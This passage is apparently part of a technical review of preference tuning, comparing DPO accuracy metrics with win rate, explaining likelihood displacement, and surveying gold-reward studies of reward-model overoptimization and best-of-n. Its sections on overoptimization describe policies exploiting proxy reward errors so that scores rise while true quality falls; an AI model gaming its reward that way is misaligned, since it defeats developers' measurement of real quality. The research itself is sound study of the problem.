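If a pair has a reference error of 6 nats, a shift of 0.1 nats toward the preferred response is enough for the pair to count as correct under implicit reward accuracy, but ranking accuracy requires a shift of 6 nats. Implicit reward accuracy can therefore make most of its gains very early, when the model has hardly moved, and then change little while win rate rises and falls.

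The two groups also summarized their results differently. Chen and colleagues followed a curve, while Rafailov and colleagues plotted many models together and looked for an overall trend. In an invented example of two training runs, accuracy always increases while win rate rises and then falls.

| Checkpoint | Run A accuracy | Run A win rate | Run B accuracy | Run B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
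| 1 | 52% | 42% | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 58% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| 4 | 61% | 51% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 64% | 43% | 72% | 42% |

The correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.90 over the first three checkpoints of both runs and −0.53 over the last three. Over all ten points it is 0.04, and it is also weak within each run, at 0.09 in run A and −0.16 in run B. These values are low because a correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the data, and this curve rises and then falls. This could also explain why Tang and colleagues found so little correlation within single runs.

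The timing of the checkpoints may also have hidden the early rise. When Rafailov and colleagues let a model move far from the reference model, its win rate peaked after about a quarter of an epoch. They measured four evenly spaced checkpoints before the end of the epoch, so most of the improvement in those runs came before the first or second measurement. Runs with a high β may still have been improving while runs with a low β were getting worse, and a plot of all the runs mixes the two.

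Finally, measurement noise pulls correlations toward zero. A win rate based on 256 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and an accuracy based on 256 pairs is about as imprecise. A weak relation could easily go unnoticed with this much noise.

So the results are compatible, and the rise-then-fall pattern probably better describes what happens during a run. This reconciliation is untested because no one appears to have published a study that measures both kinds of accuracy and win rate on the same closely spaced checkpoints.

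### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the experiments by Chen and colleagues on newer models. The evidence on accuracy and win rate comes mainly from 2024, from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters and from a few datasets of chat responses and summaries. All the win rates come from machine judges, whose errors may change as the model moves away from its reference model.

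The closest recent test used loss rather than ranking accuracy. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β at each size. They checked whether loss on 1,300 held-out preference pairs could be used to identify the combinations that did best on four chat benchmarks scored by a language model.

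Low loss was not a reliable sign of good chat performance. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.18 when pooled across sizes. The table gives the average correlation with the four benchmarks at each size.

| Qwen3 size | Correlation of low validation loss with chat performance |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 |
| 4B | 0.37 |
| 8B | 0.16 |
| 14B | 0.47 |

The fairly strong rank correlation at 1.7B comes from only 10 combinations. Two unrelated measures would show one at least that strong about one time in seven. On average, the combination with the lowest loss had a chat score 62% of the way from the best to the worst, whereas a random pick would average 50% if scores were spread evenly. At 0.6B, the model with the lowest loss was the worst of all, although two judges disagreed about the ranking at that size.

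There were large differences in quality for the loss to reflect. At 4B, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons, and the lowest-ranked combinations did worse than the model before DPO.

The problem arises partly because β changes the scale of the loss. A shift of 20 nats toward the preferred response gives a loss of 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.37 at β = 0.04, so losses at different β are not directly comparable. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates at a fixed β. The correlation with overall performance, which included tests of mathematics and other skills, still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across sizes. They trained each combination with only one random seed, so some of this spread may be due to chance.

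*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also reports win rate falling within a DPO run. With Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, win rate was 52.3% at the best checkpoint and 49.2% at the end. This fits the older pattern only loosely, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true value, which may explain part of the 3-point drop.

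### The implicit reward of preferred responses

If accuracy and loss are poor guides, another metric that DPO training already produces might do better. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026; not the Tang who led the DeepMind study) proposes using the average implicit reward of the preferred responses alone, which is positive when tuning has made them more probable on average.

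Tang used Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent that looks up records and changes bookings or accounts, and built 161 preference pairs from the agent's own attempts. Each pair contrasts an action from a successful attempt with a different action from a failed attempt at the same task. Tang trained the model with 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps, then ran the resulting agents on 375 tasks in a simulated environment. The score depended on whether the agent had completed the task, which avoids the usual problem of a judge's own preferences affecting the score.

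The paper gives training figures for three of the 16 configurations. The margin is the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred responses. Accuracy is presumably implicit reward accuracy, which DPO software normally records.

| Result on the tasks | Average reward of preferred responses | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Collapse on banking tasks | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
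| Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

Accuracy did not help identify the best of the three agents, since the worst one had the highest accuracy. Anyone who took a larger margin as a sign of a better model would also have been misled. Tang concludes that, across all 16 configurations, a positive reward on the preferred responses was the most informative of the three metrics.

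I̶n̶ these three rows, though, a small margin identifies the best agent just as well.

The agents that did worse had also trained for more steps, one of them at a higher learning rate, so all the figures may reflect only how far each model had moved from its reference model. The value of +0.03 is so close to zero, and based on so few pairs, that its sign could be due to chance. Tang tested only one model, on the tasks that supplied the training pairs.

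Other experiments make it unlikely that a positive value is necessary in general. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that many preferred responses become less probable after DPO. Tang and colleagues saw the same decline in all their runs, including the online runs that produced the best models. An agent choosing a tool often has only one or two correct actions, so making one less probable may seriously hurt performance. A summary can be good in many ways, so a model can make one good version less probable while moving toward another.

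Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect the average of log(π / π_ref) on preferred responses to be negative. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses before DPO, which makes them resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the negative of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It is zero at the start of training and negative once the model has changed. In their experiments, win rate first improved as this average fell below zero, and declined only when it fell further. Rejecting every checkpoint with a negative value would have discarded their best models.

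## Why scores on fixed pairs stop describing what the model writes

Ranking accuracy, implicit reward accuracy and the DPO loss all use the probabilities of just two responses to each prompt. Those two responses are usually a negligible share of what the model might write. If a model gives a 200-token answer an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, it will write that exact answer about once in 10^87 attempts. Making that answer a thousand times as probable still has no direct effect on what users see.

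The metrics also depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If training divides both by 100, the loss and both accuracies stay the same, while the lost probability goes to other responses. A good score on the pairs is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the model's output. Tang and colleagues trained offline models that learned to rank most of the fixed pairs correctly but did no better than chance on pairs of responses the models had written themselves. Two responses from one model are often close in quality, so part of the drop may be because those pairs were harder to rank.

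### Different models with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a prompt has only three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3. The dataset contains two preference pairs, which both compare y1 with y2 but have opposite labels. Neither pair includes y3.

If the reference model gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the tuned model does too. Each pair then has a loss of −log σ(0), or about 0.69. The loss is the same whether the tuned model's probabilities for y1, y2 and a third response are (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The second case is a limit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, but a model can get arbitrarily close to it. The table assumes a reference model with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

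| Tuned model's probabilities for y1, y2, y3 | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 nats |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.15 nats |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.54 nats |

If y3 is gibberish, the last model is useless, but no metric computed on the two pairs would show this. RLHF has two safeguards against this that standard DPO lacks. Its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, and its reward model scores y3 each time the policy produces it.

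### The general argument

The same problem arises with any realistic dataset. Suppose we list how much tuning has changed the log-probability of every possible response to every prompt. Each preference pair corresponds to a row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the dispreferred one and 0 for everything else. Multiplying that row by the list of changes gives the gap that enters the DPO loss.

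The Reddit dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has 92,000 pairs, so the matrix has 92,000 rows, one for each pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. A huge number of changes therefore produce the same gap on every pair. The changes that leave every gap as it was make up the null space of the matrix.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many policies with weight on unseen responses reach the minimum loss if two conditions hold:

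1. The null space contains a change that affects only responses in the dataset.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible response outside the dataset.

The proof starts from a policy that minimizes the loss. Without changing any gap, the proof then lowers the probability of some responses in the dataset and gives the freed probability to a response that appears in no pair.

The second condition holds for practically any language model. Rafailov and colleagues consider the first harder to meet, and use contradictory labels to meet it. It seems easier than that, because lowering the log-probabilities of all of a prompt's listed responses by the same amount never changes a gap, whatever the labels. Contradictory labels matter instead because they give the DPO loss a minimum the model can reach. With one consistent label, the loss can keep falling toward zero as the dispreferred response becomes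 less probable, however improbable the preferred response is.

Unlimited data would not necessarily help. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if preferred responses come from a distribution π_w and dispreferred ones independently from π_l, the policy with the lowest loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β).

For a response that neither distribution ever produces, the ratio is 0/0, so the data place no limit on its probability.

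The analysis so far assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted independently. In a real model, the same weights produce every response, so training can't adjust the probabilities one at a time. The null-space argument shows that the loss allows probability to move to unseen responses, but it takes experiments to find out whether training actually moves it there.

### A tree small enough to track

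Rafailov and colleagues built a toy task in which a small recurrent neural network makes three choices in a row, each among three actions. There are only 27 possible sequences, so they could track the probability of each one. They fine-tuned the network on three sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC using a single preference between two of those sequences. They repeated this at three values of β.

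All three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences, and most of it ended up on a few of them. The two sequences in the preference pair sometimes lost much of their probability. Results were noisy with all three methods. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three repeats fluctuated a lot, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions. A single preference pair is a deliberately extreme case, so the experiment doesn't show how much probability would drift with a full dataset.

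### Why both probabilities can fall

When training on a single pair makes the preferred response less probable, the cause must be the weights that responses share. If each response had its own score that could be adjusted separately, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred response's score, lower the dispreferred response's score and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more probable.

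The average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The mechanism is easiest to see with one-word responses. A language model summarizes the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden vector. Each token also has a vector, and the model scores a token higher when its vector aligns more closely with the hidden vector. To widen the gap between two tokens' scores, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

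Suppose the preferred answer is "No" and the dispreferred one is "Never", and each token has an invented vector of two numbers, the first of which might stand for disagreement. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). The table shows what happens after one step in that direction if the token vectors stay fixed.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
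| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" also moves it toward "Yes". The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.60 at β = 0.1. Both accuracy metrics count the pair as correct, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

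Razin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was largely harmless because other spellings of the same word, such as "yes", gained instead.

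For longer responses, their theory predicts larger falls when the two responses in a pair produce similar hidden vectors. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses, the similarity score is

H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w.

They computed this score for every pair in UltraFeedback and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs, ranging from low-scoring to high-scoring groups. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses fell in probability, though in the lowest-scoring group they became more probable. Similarity in wording between the two responses did not predict the falls.

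### When a fall accompanies improvement

Some fall in the probability of preferred responses is normal if the reference model has already learned to imitate them. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate at first rose while this probability fell.

Suppose half of the preferred responses are excellent and half are merely decent, and the reference model writes both kinds equally often. If tuning raises the share of excellent responses to 80%, the average change in log-probability on the preferred responses is

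0.5 · log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.5 · log(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.22 nats.

The model is better, but the average has fallen. It would have fallen by the same amount if tuning had instead raised the share of merely decent responses to 80%. The size of the fall measures how much the model has changed, not whether it has improved.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the probabilities of preferred responses must fall for the model to improve. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it depends on how closely the reference model already matches the preferred responses. If those responses came from a much better model, tuning could make them more probable and also improve the output.

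### A lower loss with a lower win rate

*Preference learning made easy* proves that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate. One of the two reasons it gives is that the loss uses fixed pairs. A model can get better at ranking those pairs while writing more bad responses that appear in none of them, as in the three-response example.

The other reason applies even when the responses are newly generated. In an example from the paper, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 93%. Each comparison is between a new response from the tuned model and one from the starting model, and β is 1.

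| Model | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| First tuned model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| Second tuned model | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |

The losses and win rates in the table follow from the paper's probabilities. The paper prints different values, but they rank the two tuned models in the same order.

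The second tuned model writes the best response 80% of the time and has a high win rate, but its loss is higher than at the start because the DPO loss measures how well a model's implicit rewards predict raters' choices. The model has almost stopped writing B, so its implicit rewards predict that C beats B more than 99% of the time, although raters slightly prefer B. Only 10% of the comparisons are between B and C, but they account for almost 40% of the loss. Win rate depends only on which responses the model writes, so these wrong predictions don't affect it.

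The second tuned model moved much farther from the starting model than the first did (1.5 nats against 0.02), and DPO is supposed to limit such movement. But a trade-off between win rate and distance can't explain the paper's other example, with win rates of 69% and 70%, because the model with the lower loss is worse on both.

The paper also plots loss against win rate for 5,000 randomly chosen distributions over A, B and C, all with a lower loss than the starting model, to show that such cases are not rare. In many pairs of these distributions, the one with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. The same happens when the starting model writes all three responses equally often. Training doesn't produce random distributions, though, so the plots can't show how often the mismatch occurs in practice. The weak correlations in real DPO runs are better evidence of that.

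### Training on fresh responses

An obvious remedy is to keep generating new pairs from the current model. If y3 in the first example makes up 20% of what the model writes, then about a third of the new pairs compare it with y1 or y2, and a rater can mark it down. Catching the drift early is important because once y3 makes up 99% of the output, only 2% of new pairs compare it with anything else.

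The 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues favoured this approach. On all four datasets, the online models generally had higher win rates than the offline models at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were also higher. The online models' labels came from a preference model trained on the same fixed comparisons, so the online models had no extra information about what people prefer.

Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline model on the result. The offline model was trained on the same responses, but not when it was likely to write them. On three of the four datasets, this barely improved on ordinary offline training. Training on pairs written by the final, much stronger online model didn't help much either. Offline training did seem to work better when at least one response in each pair came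 from the model that training started from.

More recent experiments show that the benefit depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train three models on either fixed UltraFeedback responses or the model's own responses. The same reward model labelled both sets. The table shows the change in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

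| Starting model | Fixed responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr 7B, before any preference tuning | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr 7B, after one round on fixed responses | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model | +0.16 | −1.60 |

Zephyr gained more from fixed responses in the first round and more from its own responses in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs widely varied responses to learn what the raters want, and later benefits more from high-quality ones, which it can write itself by then. Phi-2 improved little with either kind. Its win rate was only about 6%, and with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, changes this small could be due to chance.

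*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. Mistral-Base learned more from pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which were already instruction-tuned, learned more from their own responses. This makes sense, since a weak model rarely writes a very good response, and DPO can't directly promote responses missing from the data. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, improving the preferred responses consistently improved the tuned model, while the quality of the dispreferred ones made little difference. It is harder to explain why the strong responses in Tang and colleagues' experiment helped so little. They may have been too far from anything the starting model would write.

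The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues that a model's own responses help mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. Its experiments support this, but on AlpacaEval, which consists largely of open-ended requests, Llama's own responses brought three times the gain of the fixed ones.

Training on fresh responses can also do harm. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. As with "No" and "Never", training the model away from one refusal also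 made other refusals less likely.

Training on pairs written by a range of other models did not cause this problem. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest similarity scores also avoided it and raised refusal rates instead. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred responses prevented the drop too, but raised refusal rates less than this filtering did. For this task, having two clearly different responses in each pair mattered more than having the model write them.

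Another option is to change the loss so that it no longer depends only on the gap between two responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives each response its own target probability, based on the share of the reference model's responses that it matches or beats. At β = 0.1, a response at least as good as all of them should become ten times as probable, while one that matches or beats half of them should become about one-fifteenth as probable. The loss rises again if training pushes a response below its target.

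On a set of programming problems, the model tuned with this method solved 32.7% and the one tuned with DPO solved 30.2%, each with an uncertainty of at least one percentage point. The targets still apply only to responses in the training data, so a developer would have to sample from the tuned model to find out how it distributes the rest of its probability.

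## How true quality rises and falls as the reward score climbs

RLHF scores the policy's own responses, which fixed pairs can miss, but training then favours any response that the reward model overrates. Gold-reward experiments measure how much of a rise in proxy reward reflects better responses.

### The first gold-reward curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with reinforcement learning using PPO, then the usual algorithm for RLHF. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which describes the same design, explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies because it stands in for people, and so should be too complex for a proxy to capture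 fully, just as human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

With both methods, the average gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Individual prompts followed this pattern less closely. The table shows which answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from larger and larger samples for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

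| Samples (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to select the right answer, but with a hundred, a wrong answer replaced it. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

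### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the average curves with two short formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The gain in gold reward is then

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each curve, unrelated to the rater agreement α and the penalty β in earlier sections. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon losses offset the gains.

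True quality peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for a best-of-n curve. Gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million.

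The formulas also give the share of the peak gain that remains at other distances, whatever the constants.

| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

Stopping somewhat early therefore sacrifices little true quality. But the peak is hard to predict, especially in reinforcement learning, where its location depends exponentially on α/β. Raising α/β from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from about 55 nats to about 99.

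Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit is partly to be expected. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula wasn't tested in advance this way, and it can't hold at very small distances because its slope there is infinite.

The experiments also varied the sizes of the proxy reward model, the preference dataset and the policy. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had nearly the same α as small ones but a lower β, so gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size made little difference to overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained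 less than the one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the reference model without raising the gold reward, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

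The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, has a short derivation. Rank all the responses that the reference model could write by proxy reward, and let u be the share that rank below a given response. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density,

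log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u),

and the average of log u for the highest of n samples is −1/n.

Four samples give 0.64 nats, 16 give 1.84, 256 give 4.55 and 8,192 give 8.01. The derivation uses only ranks, so these values are the same whether the reward model is excellent or useless.

The formula also assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. Best-of-16 then returns the better output almost every time, which puts it 0.69 nats from the reference model, while the formula gives 1.84. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response, so it is negligible for long responses. If the most likely response had a probability of one in a billion,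 the formula would be off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. For one-word answers, the error can be large.

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL because it grows so differently in each. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

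Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance alone also can't show which method is more exposed to a reward model's errors. A small move can concentrate probability on a flaw that lies close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a response that the proxy wrongly scores highly 10% of the time, and an excellent one 0.1% of the time. A policy that always writes the first is worse than one that always writes the second, even though it is only 2.3 nats from the reference model and the other is 6.9 nats away.

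### Later tests of the curve

Gold-reward experiments can't detect errors in the gold model, but some questions have answers that can be checked without one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, used a reward model to choose one, and checked whether that answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
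|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Overoptimization is therefore not just a product of having one reward model grade another. It also happened at a short distance from the reference model. Drawing 512 samples gives a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats, and on BIG-Bench Hard that was enough to wipe out nearly all the correct answers. The size of the fall clearly depends on the reward model and the task, so an n that is safe for one pairing may not be safe for another.

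A faulty proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. In an example from Wahi, the proxy scores every response too high by the same amount but still ranks them perfectly, so a larger n never lowers true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns as optimization increases: true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

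They also present a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once, which would let a developer safely stop looking for further gains once quality starts to fall. But the theorem, as stated, covers any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. For example, if a response with proxy rank u has a true reward of 100u − 177.6u² + 92.4u³, the average true reward under best-of-n rises from 13.9 at n = 1 to 14.8 at n = 2, falls to 14.0 at n = 10, and rises again to 14.8 at n = 1,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if a response's true reward changes direction at most once as its proxy reward increases, which is plausible for many reward models but not guaranteed.

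Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the gold-reward design with PPO. They used a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion, and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. When they trained the reward model only once, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. They then collected new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and tuned the policy again, for a total of four rounds. The best version pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the reference model each round. Its gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though some overoptimization remained and the improvements diminished after three rounds.

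Gao and colleagues had predicted a larger benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, their formula becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is k times the single-round gain at distance d/k, so four rounds would make the peak four times as high. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round continues from the last policy. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, continuing from the last policy was the worst option, because a policy that had overoptimized once rarely recovered. Their setup isn't quite a fair test of the formula, which splits one distance into short rounds, because their first round already ran well past its peak. Still, their results give no reason to expect gains to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

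### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also has this problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. They plotted GPT-4 win rate against KL divergence for the 63 Pythia configurations described earlier. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, both across the finished models and when they added checkpoints from within the runs. DPO and SLiC showed the same rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF, so the result isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries.

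In the runs that moved far from the reference model, quality peaked within the first 25% of the epoch, after at most about 23,000 preference pairs (180 updates of 128 pairs each). The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates, so these models had trained at the full rate for at most about 30 updates when they started to get worse.

The size of the model being trained mattered more here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved farther from its reference model than the larger ones and deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9-billion model deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The two results may still agree, because in DPO the model being trained is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

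Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is √KL, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump when plotted against d, but they don't establish how steep the decline becomes. At four times the peak's KL divergence, 61% of the peak gain remains under the reinforcement learning formula and none under the quadratic in d.

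Longer responses might explain the decline, since DPO tends to make models wordier. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but the decline remained and may have worsened.

### How far a given amount of data can take a model

None of these formulas includes the number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied that number but found no clean pattern. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula that includes it, starting from a simplified model of the whole problem.

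In their model there is a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (a number here, not the function σ(z) used earlier). A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable answer with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between responses, collected without knowing which prompt will come up. The reference model knows nothing about the rewards, while the tuned model may use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its KL divergence stays within the budget K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

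σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

So there are two separate limits, one from distance and one from data, and the lower one applies.

The proof of the distance limit starts from a general inequality. For any positive number t, the average of t · (reward − mean) under the tuned model is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t · (reward − mean)) under the reference model. With normally distributed rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

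gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t, √(2K)/σ, turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved this limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. No training method can beat it, although a reward with heavier tails might allow more. It also explains why √KL is the natural scale for these plots.

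The data limit depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. At best, the tuned model picks the highest of roughly 2pM normally distributed rewards. The expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

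Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy comes close to the limit. They use all M comparisons to compare every pair in a small set of responses, which lets them rank about √(2M) responses. The gain then grows with K until K reaches log(p√(2M)). The table uses p = 0.1, chosen only for illustration.

| Comparisons (M) | KL at which the data limit takes over | Largest possible gain | KL up to which the constructed case keeps improving |
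|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 2.6 nats |
| 100,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 3.8 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ | 5.0 nats |

With a budget of 5 nats, the largest possible gain is 3.2σ in every row, so more data would not raise it. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing the budget from 7.6 to 20 nats would not raise the largest possible gain either.

The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only 2.3 more nats, or about half that based on the constructed case. But nobody knows p for a real dataset, and a p ten times smaller would lower the budget by 2.3 nats, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one. A small p also weakens the claim that the two limits nearly match. At p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, the upper limit still allows gains up to 6.4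 nats, while the constructed case guarantees nothing.

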